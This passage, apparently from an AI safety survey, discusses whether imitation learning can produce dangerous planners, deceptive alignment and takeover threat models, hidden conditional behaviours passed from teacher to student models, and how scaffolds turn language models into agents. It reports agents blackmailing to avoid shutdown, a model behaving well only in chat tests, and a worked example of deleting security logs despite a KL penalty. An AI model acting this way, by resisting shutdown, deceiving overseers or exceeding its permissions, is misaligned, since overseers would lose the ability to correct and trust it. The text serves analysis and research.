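Dubiński and colleagues are also concerned about models with secret loyalties, which behave well until they can subtly advance someone's agenda. Because such models are hard to create and measure, they tested a simpler conditional behaviour. Their teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on number sequences from this teacher answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never for prompts with men's names. Dang and colleagues ran a similar test with a teacher that deleted things only after a trigger phrase,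 and its students did not inherit the rule. Only half of that teacher's training examples had taught it to delete, so the preference may have been too weak to pass on.

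## Could a system trained only to imitate become a dangerous planner?

Dubiński and colleagues' student models tried to hack a chess program because researchers had altered their teacher model. Some AI safety researchers worry that imitation could also produce a harmful planner from the records of harmless people. They worry mainly about very capable systems that pursue goals over long periods. Money, computing power and protection from shutdown would help with almost any goal, so a planner might seek them whatever it ultimately wanted. Most people make plans without trying to seize as much of these as they can, and a safe imitator would have to copy that restraint along with the planning.

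### Krueger's argument

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, sets out the worry in three steps:

1. A flexible model that favours simple explanations, trained to imitate human decisions, should learn a good approximation of the process that produces them. That process involves planning.
2. We should not expect the model to learn exactly the right process.
3. Imitation might therefore produce an AI whose planning differs from what its developers wanted. Such a planner would probably seek things like resources and could be dangerous.

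Leela's chess network supports the first step, at least for chess, because it learned to consider later moves through supervised learning. The rest of the argument depends on what happens when the copy is slightly wrong. In Krueger's example, a person plans over a limited period, or would be satisfied with limited success, and the AI infers a version of the planning without those limits. If an office manager orders paper three months ahead, a copy that plans a thousand years ahead might place nearly the same orders. The difference would appear only when the copy got a chance to secure the supply permanently, perhaps by taking over the paper mill.

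Krueger lists three objections:

- The person may have used information that the records omit. Without it, the model may learn something very different from the person's planning.
- Mistakes in the copy may be fairly harmless.
- Developers could choose a type of model that cannot easily represent planning.

A copy that lacks information the person had would be less likely to plan as the person does, but also less reliable, as in Ortega and colleagues' box game. A model that cannot plan would be less worrying, but it would probably predict planners less accurately. The danger therefore depends largely on whether the mistakes would be harmless. Krueger was very uncertain about how serious the problem is.

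### Why a good imitation should be safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a very advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who gained it would accept human extinction.
3. An imitator that gained total control and then allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and easy to tell apart from one.
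4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.
5. It will therefore probably not take control and allow extinction.

Training pushes the imitator towards being indistinguishable from a person, which they regard as a safe target. Anyone who predicts disaster therefore needs to explain in detail how training would miss that target. Cohen and Hutter rewrite six such explanations as numbered premises and dispute each one. Their version of Krueger's argument has four:

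1. "Accomplish X in the best possible way" is often a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would".
2. An imitator will probably find that some human actions are most simply described as the best possible way to accomplish X.
3. In similar situations, it will then accomplish X in the best possible way and not in the human way.
4. The best possible way usually involves taking control of humanity and using all available resources to guarantee X.

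They deny premises 2 and 3. Nobody has ever acted as premise 4 describes. A person may agonise for hours over the wording of a paper, but does not first take over the world to make sure the paper is good. If "the best possible way" means ordinary human competence, premise 4 is false, and if it means taking over the world, premise 2 is false. Premise 3 would fail even if a few recorded actions happened to be the best possible, because the model has to account for all the records, and the explanation that people act like people in most situations but like perfect optimisers in a few special ones would be cumbersome.

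Krueger's own argument assumes only that the model learns human planning slightly wrong. Unlike this version, it doesn't require the model to mistake any human action for the best possible one. Cohen and Hutter also address small errors. They argue that if a small change to the model's explanation would make it fit the data better, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make that change.

This depends on which decisions the records contain. Suppose that describing human limits takes 20 extra bits, so a learner that favours simple explanations initially treats the unlimited planner as about a million (2²⁰) times more likely than the limited one. Suppose also that when the limits affect a decision, the unlimited planner gives the person's choice a tenth of the probability that the limited planner does. Each such decision divides the odds by ten, so after seven of them the learner favours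 the limited planner by about ten to one. Decisions that both planners would make in the same way leave the odds unchanged, even if the records contain a billion of them.

People constantly show some of their limits when they go home in the evening, stop at a good enough draft or turn down better-paid jobs. Ordinary records should therefore contain far more than seven informative decisions about how hard people usually try, but they contain much less about what people would do with far greater power.

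Another possibility, raised in the discussion of Krueger's post, is that a neural network might learn to plan in general before it learns the human limits on planning. It could then be dangerous partway through training even if the finished imitation would have been good.

### A reasoner inside the imitator

An accurate imitator might also contain a planner that acts for itself. Cohen and Hutter take this argument from a remark in 2023 by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and state it in two premises:

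1. An imitator that can simulate people choosing means to their ends must contain the ability to choose means to ends.
2. The part with this ability will probably discover that the best way to achieve its ends is to gain control over people, and will do so.

Yudkowsky's remark, as Cohen and Hutter cite it, covers only the first premise. They accept that an imitator may need to reason about means and ends as people do, somewhat lazily and fairly well. They deny the second premise because someone must give a planning subroutine a goal, a list of available actions and a description of their effects.

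Suppose the imitator is predicting a person who wants to have computers manufactured and who can send emails and use a bank account. The subroutine may work out which emails would achieve this, but this does not send them, and the imitator uses the result only to predict what the person will type. The subroutine's output could carry out a plan directly only if its task were to plan with changes to the computer's memory as its available actions, and imitating people never requires that.

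This is a good reply to the argument as stated, since being able to plan does not give a system a goal of its own. But it does not rule out danger when the person being imitated would make a dangerous plan, because an accurate imitator would output that plan as its prediction.

The other three arguments that Cohen and Hutter dispute are more speculative. In 2008, Yudkowsky suggested that accurate prediction requires choosing what to think about, and that the part of the system that chooses might take over the world to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter answer that its choices have only ever affected the computation around it, so it has no reason to consider effects outside that computation. In 2016, Paul Christiano described a predictor that gives weight to the idea that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data and will insert harmful "mistakes" at a moment that suits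 them. Cohen and Hutter reply that the data can be explained more simply without the beings. Gwern Branwen's 2022 story imagined a model that comes to believe it is a superintelligence in a story and acts out the part. But human authors do not know how to take over the world, so an accurate imitation of their fiction would not contain a working plan.

### Behaving well only during training

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe a trained network that has a goal of its own and knows enough about its training objective to seem better suited to it than it is. They call this deceptive alignment. Cohen and Hutter point out that the examples in that paper all concern reinforcement learning, and that it claims only that deceptive alignment might happen. They adapt the argument to imitation as follows:

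1. Training could produce a network that simulates how a person would act and outputs the result.
2. It could instead produce a network in which a goal-directed part, the subagent, controls the output.
3. The subagent would naturally come to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs during training affect how its weights change, and that its later outputs will affect the world.
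4. It would therefore imitate people well during training, which would protect its weights from change.
5. After training, it would take control over humanity to achieve its goal.
6. Both networks fit the records equally well, so training might produce the second.

They deny premises 3 and 4. Against premise 3, they argue that training favours a subagent only if it helps the network predict. Events after a prediction do not affect whether the subagent helped, so a useful subagent could treat the world as ending with each prediction. It also does not need any belief about which object in the world it is.

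This argument is less convincing for a model trained on internet text than for the copy in the maze. That text describes how developers train and use language models, so a model could learn the facts in premise 3 by reading. It would still have to apply those facts to its own choices, and training on fixed records gives it no practice at doing so.

The case against premise 4 is about how training changes the network's weights. A deceptive network must contain a part that predicts the person, and during training the subagent's only useful job is to approve those predictions. Cohen and Hutter compare it to a queen whose job is never to use her power, which a rock could do just as well. Training should therefore replace the subagent with a constant "yes", or use its weights for something more useful, such as spotting exceptions. The subagent cannot prevent this by acting cleverly, because any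 action other than approval counts against it. Cohen and Hutter say the argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's design, and parts that share weights complicate it.

It is also unclear how fast the subagent would disappear. Suppose it controls the output through a gate with the value σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where 1 means full approval. The training signal that reaches it through the gate is proportional to σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), which is 0.25 at x = 0 but only about 0.000045 at x = 10, where approval is almost full. A subagent that always approved this strongly would therefore get updates about 5,500 times smaller than at x = 0, and might last a long time unless something else weakened it, such as a penalty on large weights. Cohen and Hutter's reply is a better reason to doubt that training would build a subagent than to expect training to remove one quickly.

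Hubinger later took a fairly favourable view of prediction in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), written with Jermyn and others. They think it is easier to get a network to adopt prediction as its objective than any other training objective they know of, because prediction is so simple. But they still list a deceptive, power-seeking agent among the things a language model might turn out to be.

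### Predicting a person can be harder than being one

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that a text predictor may need more intelligence than the people who wrote the text. A person can multiply 89 by 97 and write "8,633 = 89 × 97". To predict what follows the equals sign, a model has to factor 8,633, which is harder than multiplying. A predictor also has to work out which mistakes a particular person will make, even though the person makes them without trying. It may have to predict in one pass a line that took an hour to write.

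Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays someone by guessing that person's errors. Guessing correctly doesn't mean she is equally prone to error. He concludes that it would be surprising if such models thought the way humans do.

This does not directly contradict Cohen and Hutter, whose argument is about the imitator's behavior and does not depend on how it thinks. The imitator is as safe as the person it imitates as long as the imitation is accurate. But if it thinks very differently from that person, its accuracy in familiar situations is weaker evidence that it will be accurate in unfamiliar ones.

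One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that the essay shows only that the training task is prediction, while its title makes a claim about what the trained models are. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar distinction. It argues that people are also predictors, of what their senses will deliver next, on the same level at which an AI predicts the next token. Yudkowsky's examples show that training can keep rewarding improvement beyond human ability, but not that a better predictor will have goals beyond prediction.

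Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, accepts Yudkowsky's argument but sees a way around it. Suppose a program simulates a person perfectly, including the person's random choices. Each run gives one possible action, but the training loss depends on the probability assigned to the action the person actually took. Estimating a 1% probability to within about a tenth of a percentage point takes around 10,000 runs. A network that cannot do that many runs needs a more efficient method, which might involve a planner unlike the person.

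If what the network can observe fully determines the person's next action, one simulated run gives the right prediction. Wyeth therefore suggests training on recordings of the person's brain activity as well as their actions. Developers would supply increasingly outdated recordings as training went on, to stop the network from reading off a decision the person has just made. They would also start with a new network, because a large existing model might already be much more capable than the person.

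### Situations nobody recorded

Cohen and Hutter assume that an advanced imitator will be accurate even in situations unlike those in its records. Many of the situations that matter most for safety are unlike those records, because no record shows a person who could easily take over the world.

After Grilo (2024) shared a draft of their paper online, a reader objected that people may have failed to gain total control because they lacked the ability rather than the desire. If so, the historical record is weak evidence of what an imitator with greater abilities would do. A defender of the paper answered that most people's desire for more power shrinks as they gain it. Someone with $10 million, for example, would usually rather invest it than gamble it on a chance of $10 trillion. The objection weakens the first premise of Cohen and Hutter's positive argument but leaves the second largely intact,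 because even people who would seize power would rarely want everyone to die. An imitator of a tyrant could still do enormous harm without causing extinction.

*Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes a more detailed disagreement about unfamiliar situations. Karnofsky and Soares, who works on AI risk, imagined a language model about a thousand times larger than GPT-3 that learns by predicting text, then gets about ten episodes of reward training to make it act exactly as a particular safety researcher, Alice, would. Both agreed that a fully faithful imitation of Alice would be safe. Soares was about 85% confident that training an AI to do original research of this kind would produce something dangerous by default, while Karnofsky thought this much less likely.

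When Alice reaches a problem unlike any she has seen, she reconsiders her overall aim, gathers knowledge that could be useful later and removes obstacles. Soares argues that a model without these habits would fail to predict her research. He adds that the habits work for almost any goal, and that the model gets plenty of examples because people act this way in all sorts of text.

Alice's restraint is harder to learn reliably. The model can easily predict that she will not murder a stranger for money without learning why. She would refuse even if she secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, because murdering strangers would be a poor way to do it. Her good behaviour in ordinary situations is therefore consistent with many goals, and observing it does not change the odds between them. Soares also expects errors in goal-seeking to correct themselves, because a system can notice that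 it is failing to gain knowledge or resources, but nothing similar would correct an error in its restraint.

This argument is a stronger version of Krueger's worry because it explains why more data might not remove the error. But it assumes the model does not infer Alice's motives from everything else she and other people write. People avoid murder and also discuss why it is wrong, and a model that connects these discussions to their actions would predict text better. Neither this argument nor Cohen and Hutter's assumption of accurate imitation establishes how far such learning would extend.

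Wyeth also disagrees with Cohen and Hutter here. He suspects that imitation with very large neural networks is not safe by default, but he thinks making an imitator behave properly in new situations is a fairly conventional machine learning problem. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019) raised the concern that people may not be safe in extreme circumstances, in which case even a perfectly accurate imitation would be unsafe too.

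### When the teacher is another AI

Cohen and Hutter defend imitating humans. They consider reinforcement learning agents that plan over long periods much more dangerous, because training makes those agents as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. If the teacher is such an agent, the first two premises of their positive argument no longer apply. If the teacher would seize power given the chance, a perfect copy of it would too.

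Their replies about subroutines and deception still have some force against dangers that the imitation process might add, but not against dangers that come from the teacher. Filtering the teacher's records may not remove those dangers, because students can inherit faults that do not appear in the records.

This problem can also arise when developers intend to imitate people, because some text comes from AI systems. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a predictor asked for exceptionally good work may infer that an AI wrote it. Suppose AI systems write 10% of the papers in a field, one in a thousand of those papers is brilliant, and only one in a million human papers is. If the prompt calls for a brilliant paper, the probability that an AI wrote it is

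(0.1 × 0.001) / (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.000001) ≈ 99%

An accurate predictor would then write mostly as an AI would. If it expected that AI to have harmful goals, its writing might reflect those goals. Hubinger and colleagues would not trust even a human-level model that was doing its best to mimic a malign superintelligence. They propose choosing prompts that make a human author more likely. But a prompt can only include things the model could observe, such as a human name at the top of a paper, which does not guarantee that a human wrote it.

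Branwen's story is also harder to dismiss in this case, because a sufficiently capable AI author might be able to supply a working plan for taking over the world, which a human author cannot.

### Many fast copies

A person's power is limited partly because there is only one of them. Developers can run many copies of an imitator at once, each faster than a person thinks. A thousand copies running at 100 times human speed would do 100,000 years' worth of thinking in a year. Even if each copy closely matched a person in conversation, the copies together could have much more power than that person.

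Wyeth regards speed as one of the main benefits, because a trustworthy copy of a safety researcher could do the researcher's work perhaps 100 times faster. He thinks a typical copy of a person would care at least somewhat about the original. But he expects a copy to drift from the original's aims over time unless it keeps studying that person, and he says that running a copy 10,000 times faster than everything around it could drive it insane.

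Rare errors also matter more when there are many copies. If an imitator fails to show human restraint once in a million tasks, a person who tested it on a thousand tasks would probably never notice. A service that ran ten million tasks a day would average about ten such failures daily. Because the copies share the same weights, they could also fail together in the same unusual situation. Cohen and Hutter therefore need a stronger guarantee than that the imitator is hard to distinguish from a human in an ordinary test.

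### Reward training after imitation

Developers often train a model by imitation and then by reward. A common safeguard is to penalise the model for moving away from the original predictor, called the base policy. For one action, the quantity that training tries to maximise is

reward − β × ln(π(a | s) / π_base(a | s))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this safeguard is unreliable when the base policy is a predictor of a trusted person, even if the person is safe.

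Suppose a person in an unfamiliar situation would never delete the security logs. A predictor with no records of this situation cannot rule deletion out, so it gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A model that always deletes the logs incurs a penalty of β × ln(1,000), or about 6.9β, so deletion is worthwhile if it brings more reward than that. If the penalty used the person's probability, which is zero, no finite reward could make up for it. A system seeking reward also has a reason to look for unfamiliar situations, because the predictor rules out less there. One proposed alternative is an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but so far this requires too much computation to use exactly.

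*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) gives a different account of the same danger. People who behave nicely in a text usually don't turn on everyone by the end, so Byrnes expects a model trained to predict such text to be mostly nice too. In his account, training on human approval then removes much of the rude and incoherent behaviour. But it cannot distinguish a model that is nice from one that will stay nice only until it has an opportunity to turn on people, so the ratio between the two stays the same. Rewarding the model for completing tasks by any means then makes the second kind more common. This is how Byrnes thinks the process works, and he has not measured it, though the student models in Khalifa and colleagues' study similarly began to cheat often only after reward reinforced a few imitated examples of cheating.

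It therefore matters how much reward training changes a model. Byrnes offers a partly invented example in which a model's chance of producing a difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after text prediction, 1% after training on approval, and 30% after reward for correct answers. Text prediction accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the chance increases. He concludes that the language models of the time got their abilities mainly from imitation, but says that concern should grow if reward training comes to supply more of those abilities.

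In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes agrees with Cohen and Hutter that imitators of humans are not ruthless by default, but he still expects superintelligence to be dangerous. As in his debate with Wyeth, he thinks pure imitation cannot go far beyond what people already know, so he expects developers to eventually turn to systems that search for whatever actions achieve their goals.

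Cohen and Hutter recommend that regulators restrict long-term planning agents and treat imitation learners more lightly. Their argument supports lighter treatment for a system that imitates humans and gets no reward training. To apply the rule to a commercial language model, a regulator would need to know how much of the model's training data came from other AI systems and how much reward training followed.

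## Can a program around a text predictor turn it into an agent?

A base model learns by imitating millions of writers who wanted different things. It can continue a physicist's letter or a conspiracy theorist's pamphlet, so it is hard to say which aims, if any, are its own. A scaffold is a program that gives the model one goal, calls it repeatedly and carries out what it writes. Whether the result is an agent depends on what the model learned from those writers and on how much of the work the scaffold does.

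### One model, many writers

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a language model sometimes infers from a text what the writer believes and wants, and that these inferences affect how the model continues the text.

Andreas demonstrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten statements that its single author believes. Andreas trained a small network to predict 10,000 of these articles without telling it who wrote which. A probe could identify the type of author from the network's internal state halfway through an article with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first type of author, 89% of what it wrote matched that type's beliefs.

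The network as a whole has no consistent beliefs, since its articles contradict one another. Andreas concludes that it isn't an agent, but that the right internal state makes it act like one of the authors.

Larger models show a similar effect. In one study that Andreas describes, researchers asked language models questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, about 38% of the answers were true. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The weights were the same each time, and none of the prompts gave any facts about the questions.

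The pseudonymous writer janus, in the 2022 essay *Simulators*, called such a model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. Murray Shanahan and colleagues defend a related view in *Role play with large language models* (2023), using the game of twenty questions as an example. A person thinks of an object before answering questions about it, but a model in the same role may never settle on one. If we regenerate its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. On this view, the characters can have goals even though the model that produces them has none.

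Critics object that reward training changes this. A network that imitates a chess grandmaster should reproduce the grandmaster's mistakes, but rewarding a network for wins doesn't train it to make them. Companies use reward to turn base models into assistants, so an assistant may be more like the network rewarded for wins. Defenders can reply that the assistant is still a character and that reward has only made the model play it more consistently. When the character would plausibly fail at a task, defenders should expect the model to fail too, while critics should expect it to look for a way around the problem.

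Most of the measurements below come from models trained with rewards, so they are good evidence of what a scaffold does for a commercial model but weaker evidence of what it would do for a pure imitator.

### A scaffold in ten lines

A working scaffold can be very short:

```
goal = "Write the total of the March invoices to total.txt"
memory = ""
observation = "Commands: list, read FILE, write FILE TEXT, done"
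repeat at most 20 times:
    prompt = goal + memory + observation
    text = model(prompt)
    command = first command found in text
    if command is "done": stop
    memory = memory + observation + text
    observation = run(command)
```

Suppose the folder contains two invoices for March and one for April. A run might go like this:

| Call | New observation | What the model writes | What the program does |
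|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The available commands | I need to see the files. list | Lists the folder |
| 2 | march_a.txt, march_b.txt, april.txt | Two are from March. read march_a.txt | Opens the file |
| 3 | Paper, £40 | read march_b.txt | Opens the file |
| 4 | Corrected copy of march_a: paper, £45 | This replaces the first invoice. write total.txt 45 | Saves the file |
| 5 | Saved | done | Stops |

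The program repeats the calls, keeps the record and turns certain words into actions, but it contains no knowledge of invoices. The model has to work out that it should look at the files, that April doesn't matter, and that the second invoice replaces the first. A worse model would add the two invoices together, and the program would save the incorrect result, 85.

*Agency from a causal perspective* divides agency into freedom, influence and adaptation. Here the program provides most of the freedom, because it determines which commands exist. It also provides all of the influence, because without it the model's words would change nothing in the folder. Adaptation needs both the program, which returns the result of each command, and the model, which has to change its next step accordingly.

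The goal also depends on both the program and the model. Changing "March" to "April" in the first line of the prompt changes the task without changing the model's weights. But that line has an effect only because the model tends to continue a stated goal with steps towards it. A generator of random words would not pursue the goal, even if every prompt included it.

A base model has learned to continue such records in a likely way, which may not complete the task. It might continue with a complaint about paperwork, or write "list" and then invent the contents of the folder. A practical scaffold therefore cuts the text off after the first command, and often puts examples of successful runs at the start of the prompt.

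Kenton and colleagues' test for agency applies to the combined system too. Suppose someone alters the write command so that it saves every number backwards. After writing 45, a good system would read total.txt, find 54, and write 54 so that the file contains 45. It would have changed its action because the action's effects had changed. A system that always wrote 45 and stopped, even after finding 54 in the file many times, would only be following the usual order of steps. The same ten-line program could produce either result, depending on the model.

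### Early scaffolds and weak models

ReAct, from 2022, is close to the loop above. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes the model as alternating between reasoning and acting, and receiving feedback from its environment. Reflexion, from 2023, adds learning between attempts without changing the model's weights. After a failure, the model writes down what went wrong, and the program includes that note in the prompt for the next attempt.

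Generative Agents, also from 2023, put 25 characters in a simulated town called Smallville. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *AI Wellbeing* how it works. Each character begins with a written backstory that includes its job, relationships and goals. The program records everything the character observes. It prompts the model to rate each memory's importance, draw general conclusions from the memories, and write a plan for the day, which the model can revise as events occur.

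The models of the time were often too weak to use these structures well. Andreas gives an example from a version of GPT-3, which followed the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died" by saying that the mother always made it for the writer in childhood. In a scaffold, this kind of contradiction could lead a model to make a plan that relies on a file it had already deleted.

Andreas also lists more basic limits. The models could take in only a few thousand tokens, too few for a full set of beliefs and goals, and they couldn't form long-term memories. A transformer also does limited computation per token. The models could make up for this by writing out intermediate steps, but those steps took up space needed for the task.

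Errors compound in a loop as they do when a clone drives through a maze. Models also make more errors when their earlier responses contain errors, according to findings cited in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026). A base model that does this is predicting well, because a writer who has just made several mistakes will probably make another.

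Reflection has a similar problem, because a weak model may misdiagnose its own failure. Rodionov cites a study in which models that tried to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback sometimes did worse than before. A program can store the model's diagnosis and repeat it in every later prompt, which does harm if the diagnosis is wrong.

### What a scaffold adds when the model stays the same

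If a model is good enough, the right scaffold can greatly improve its performance. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment on a number puzzle in which a simple scaffold raised a model's success rate from about 7% to as much as 74%. In another, OpenAI's o1-preview attempted machine learning competitions, and a better scaffold raised the share of its solutions that beat the median human competitor from 13.6% to 59.1%.

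Rodionov tested newer models in autumn 2026, mainly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 games whose rules the player has to discover. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how few actions it uses compared with people. Each model worked inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it could always use files and run programs. Rodionov compared four versions:

- a general agent, whose instructions and tools were the same for every kind of task;
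- the same agent with one changed instruction, which asked it to stop and report whenever it was unsure how to proceed;
- that agent with a program that restarted lost games automatically;
- an agent that Rodionov had built for these games, which also sorted its records by level and attempt and had to keep a written account of how each game worked.

In the second version, no person read the reports. The program answered each one with the same reminder of the goal and a suggestion to reread the task description if necessary.

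| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | Told to report difficulties | With automatic restarts too | Built for these games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 70.8 | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 89.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 |

The most surprising result is that scores rose by 2 to 11 points when the program took over just the decision to restart. The agents could already restart on their own, and the task description told them to do so after losing, but they did not always apply this rule well.

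The model still mattered more than the scaffold. Moving the general agent from the weakest setting to the strongest added 62 points, while the specialised scaffold added between 8 and 26. The scaffold's smallest gain came with the strongest model, but this doesn't show that scaffolds matter less as models improve, because that model had only about 10 points left to gain. The scaffold recovered 8 of them, compared with 26 out of 72 with the weakest setting.

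Some of the improvement may come from extra computation. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the specialised agent used nearly seven times as much as the general one, measured by a weighted count of tokens. Rodionov did not compare the agents with computation held equal, so we can't tell how much the added structure helps by itself.

The changed instruction also helped outside the games for which Rodionov developed it. It raised the average score on a set of 106 labyrinths in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.2 points. Its effect on 89 practical command-line tasks was small and inconsistent, ranging from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3.

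These results compare one scaffold with another. Without any scaffold, the models could not have made a move, and every score would have been zero. In that trivial sense the program contributes everything, so a single percentage for its share of an agent's ability would mean little.

### Does a model stay as safe inside a scaffold?

Developers commonly measure a model's safety by asking it questions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether the answers change when a scaffold handles the question. Six leading models answered questions directly and through three kinds of scaffold, giving 60,112 scored responses. The questions tested for social bias, false beliefs, needless refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong).

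Two of the scaffolds, ReAct and a system of several cooperating models, each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points on average, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. The third, map-reduce, lowered the share by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, sends them to separate model calls and combines the results.

At least part of that drop may come from a change in the test. Many of the questions were multiple-choice, and the map-reduce program usually lost the answer options when it split a question into separate calls. In a sample of 150 questions, 75 had options before the split, but at most five still had them at any one position among the calls. Gringras found that changing questions from multiple-choice to open-ended could raise or lower a score by 5 to 20 points, depending on the test.

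The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Developers therefore cannot assume that a scaffold that is harmless with one model will be harmless with another.

Still, the models in this study only answered questions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young are more concerned about what happens when a model can act. They compare two ways of testing whether a model would copy itself to avoid being replaced. In a questionnaire, researchers tell the model in a short paragraph that it will be replaced tomorrow and could secretly copy itself, then ask whether it would. In a real office, an agent would find the news in an email, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy. Nobody would point out that it could copy itself or give it a yes-or-no choice.

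They identify four differences between the two cases. An agent's input is longer and messier, it can take many more actions, it gets feedback over many steps, and its scaffold prompts it to plan and remember. A model's answer to the questionnaire would predict the agent's behaviour only if none of these differences mattered much and the model was good at predicting what it would do.

The evidence they cite gives some reason for concern. In one study, models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents. In another, agents with harmless instructions used blackmail in up to 96% of runs to avoid being shut down. In a third, a misaligned model given standard training on human feedback then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this evidence preliminary, and most of it does not separate the effects of the four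 differences.

These findings are compatible with Gringras's. Sending the same question through a loop usually changes little, while giving the model tools and a realistic situation can change a lot. This makes sense for a system that learned by imitation, because what people write that they would do in an emergency does not always match accounts of what people did in one, and a model trained on both could reproduce the difference.

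Training the model inside a scaffold would help, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt it would be enough. Customers can put a model in scaffolds that its developer has never seen, with different tools and kinds of memory.

### Butlin on models in scaffolds

On Butlin's 2022 view, base models are not agents because they never learned from the consequences of their outputs. In a later paper, *The agency in language agents*, Butlin considers models in scaffolds. He writes in the abstract, listed on PhilPeople, that it is not obvious that these systems are agents, since they select their outputs by querying a language model.

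According to Sorbonne Université's lecture on the paper, Butlin's new criterion is that a system is an agent if and only if it can produce outputs that may be explained by its sensitivity to instrumental value. This sensitivity requires the system to modify itself in response to information about its goals, so that it becomes more likely to choose outputs that serve those goals over several steps. The modification could be a note in memory rather than a change to the weights, as long as the system learns from its notes systematically and not by luck.

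The lecture lists Butlin's verdicts on four kinds of system:

| System | Is it an agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without fine-tuning | Borderline | It may learn during a conversation, but perhaps not systematically |
| Chatbot trained on human feedback | Yes, with a reservation | Reward taught it to choose useful words, but for single replies and not whole conversations |
| Generative Agents | Yes | Memory, reflection and listed goals let it learn which actions help |
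| Reflexion | Clearly yes | Its designers built it to draw lessons from its attempts and use them |

This change matters for imitators because a frozen copy that failed Butlin's earlier test could pass this one if a program recorded the results of its actions and the copy used those results to do better.

But a scaffold can have a memory without the system learning much from it. Rodionov tested this by giving agents seven tutorial labyrinths, with full maps, before the scored one, and letting them keep their records throughout. With the tutorials, the general agent's average score fell from 50.9 to 46.7 using GPT-5.5 at high effort, but rose from 60.4 to 62.6 using GPT-5.6-sol at extra high effort. An agent that does worse after relevant practice may still learn within a single labyrinth, but its memory alone is poor evidence of the systematic learning that Butlin requires. Judgments about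 whether a scaffold produces an agent should therefore depend on which model it uses.

### Do these systems have beliefs and desires?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go further than Butlin. They argue that on most philosophical theories, systems like the characters in Smallville have beliefs and desires as well as agency.

Their main example is a character whose backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and used their suggestions. On one popular theory, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The character seems to meet this condition. On Dennett's approach, we should attribute the goal to the character because the day's conversations are hard to explain without it. On a third theory, beliefs and desires are representations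 with the right causal role, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can point to sentences in the character's memory, which the program feeds to the model when it plans.

They accept that some theories give a different answer. If wanting something requires being disposed to feel pleasure at it, and the character cannot feel anything, then the character has no desires.

Without a limit, the argument would also imply that puppets have desires. According to the Sorbonne lecture, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore add a Reality Requirement, under which something has no mental states of its own if someone else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. A marionette fails because the puppeteer decides each movement, and a character in a novel fails because the author decides what it does. They argue that the characters in Smallville pass because no designer had beliefs about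 each thing the characters would do.

On the simulator view, a model that works out what a party planner would do next resembles a novelist, and the planner may be only a character. This objection matters only if the model has beliefs and desires of its own, a question that *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines. If it does, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who compare the model to a cerebral cortex, could answer that it is part of the agent rather than a separate author. That answer works better for a model that serves one character than for one that generates the behavior of all 25.

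Butlin accepts that these characters represent goals but denies that this is enough for desire. The Sorbonne lecture illustrates the point with the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who turns on every radio he finds but sees nothing good in doing so. He has a state that combines with his beliefs to produce action, yet it doesn't seem to give him any reason to act. For Butlin, desires must also guide genuine practical reasoning, and a system must acquire and revise them in ways that tend to make them fit together. In Smallville, the designers wrote the goals, and the characters' reflection changed their memories but not those goals.

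The first of Butlin's extra conditions depends on what the model has learned. It may have learned to find actions that serve a stated goal because this helped it predict people who do the same, much as Leela's chess network learned to look ahead by imitating a search program.

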